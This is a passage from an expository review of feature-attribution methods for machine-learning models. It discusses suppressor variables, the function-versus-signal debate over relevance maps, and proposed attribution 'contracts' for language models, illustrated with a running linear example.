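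The watermark study by Clark and colleagues includes a case similar to the light. Networks trained on the balanced pictures performed equally well on pictures with and without the watermark. Removing a watermark changes all the affected pixels together, so the network has nothing left to cancel. Large relevance on a suppressor therefore doesn't imply that the network will do worse when the suppressor is absent.

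### Should a map show the function or the signal?

Haufe and colleagues (npj Artificial Intelligence, 2026) trace these difficulties to a missing definition. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never specifies which features would be correct to highlight, so the problem is defined only by the algorithm meant to solve it. Testing can also be circular, because common tests rely on deleting features, as do some of the methods being tested, such as Shapley values.

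Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers find out what the users of an explanation need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. Researchers should then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with a known answer, and only afterwards work on qualities such as robustness. Haufe and colleagues hold that explaining the model's function alone is not enough for checking a model, making discoveries or choosing interventions, because these purposes depend on how the data arise.

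The opposing view is that a map should describe the function, so if a model responds to a suppressor, the map should show it. Janzing and colleagues made perhaps the strongest case for this view in 2019, with an argument for marginal filling that considers only how a program's inputs affect its output. On this view, the three data sets above should get the same map, because the program and the input are the same. Samek and colleagues likewise wrote that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view."

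Chen and colleagues agree that being true to the model is best for most applications. When they explained a linear model that predicts death within five years, conditional filling gave relevance to body mass index, which the model didn't use.

The electrode example is a practical argument for the function view. If the electrode comes loose, the output jumps from 1 to 3, and a map with zero relevance on x2 doesn't show this risk. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup should know that x2 matters.

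But the function view still makes assumptions about the inputs. Janzing and colleagues themselves say that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what its value should have been instead. Their answer, marginal filling, takes the alternative values from the data. The gradient, (1, −1), describes the linear function without a reference point, but it doesn't divide the output among the features.

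As of early December 2026, the paper by Haufe and colleagues appears to have no published reply. The two views are closer than they first seem. Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to find all the features a model uses and remove the rest. This developer would keep x2, because removing it and retraining would raise the error to 0.5. Haufe and colleagues accept that most existing methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but they object to reading the result as an answer to a different question, such as a physician's question of whether a feature has biological relevance. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that an input with high relevance is related to the target in the world.

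Which question most users are asking remains in dispute. Haufe and colleagues have the better argument here. A radiologist who compares a map with tissue that looks cancerous is asking about the signal, and a map of the function can mislead the radiologist even when it is accurate.

Their demand is hard to meet. They acknowledge that recommending interventions generally requires a causal model, which people rarely have and which observational data can't determine. They also concede that no formal proof can show that a formal problem matches what the users wanted. For ordinary photographs, the question about the signal may go unanswered, and deletion tests don't answer it either.

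With DFAX, Li and Ting side more strictly with the data. Gjølbye and colleagues take a middle position, since PatternLocal uses correlations in the data to explain the model's output.

### Tying the test to the question

If different users ask different questions, we can't judge every map with one test. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that every relevance map come with a "contract" that states the question the map is meant to answer. A contract has five parts: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the process that generates the output, and the features that may receive relevance. A test should then change only those features, keep the fixed parts fixed, and measure the change in the stated score.

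The proposal is mainly about language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take their own earlier tokens as input. Nguyen computed integrated gradients for a model's answers to 120 questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total relevance and the question 25 per cent. Someone who wants to know which words of the prompt mattered should hold the earlier tokens fixed. When Nguyen did so, about half of the five most relevant prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit also reordered the prompt tokens, and the two orders had a rank correlation of only 0.62.

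Nguyen also found that two common standards, completeness and the deletion test, can conflict. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and this selection can switch abruptly along the path of integrated gradients. With 200 steps, the gap between the summed relevances and the actual change in the output had a median of 47 per cent of that change, so the maps would fail if judged by completeness. Yet their rankings were useful for predicting the effect of deletions, since deleting tokens in order of relevance beat a random order for 91 per cent of the outputs. The size of the gap was only weakly related to success in the deletion test (a rank correlation of −0.26).

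The same approach works for the running example, where each question has its own answer and needs different information:

| Question | Answer for x1 and x2 | Needed besides the model and the input |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output rise with each number? | (1, −1) | Nothing |
| How far does the output fall if a number becomes 0? | (3, −2) | The replacement value |
| How much does the error grow if we retrain without a feature? | (1, 0.5) | Labelled data |
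| How much does the signal in each feature contribute? | (1, 0) | The covariances of the features |
| How far does the output fall if someone sets x2 to 0 in the world? | 0 or −2, for x2 only | What causes what |

Nguyen doesn't say which contract suits which application, and the five parts of a contract are not enough to identify the signal. For a classifier, the parts are the class score, the class, the step from input to output, the input features, and what is held fixed, which here is nothing. All three data sets with w = (1, −1) therefore have the same contract, although their correct maps differ. One could extend the part about what is held fixed to cover the choice between marginal and conditional filling, which Nguyen mentions as related.

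The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* comes closer, because it includes the reference point and the distribution of replacement values. A reader could then see that a map of (0, 1) used the baseline (3, 3), but would still need the covariances to tell whether (3, 3) is the distractor in this input.
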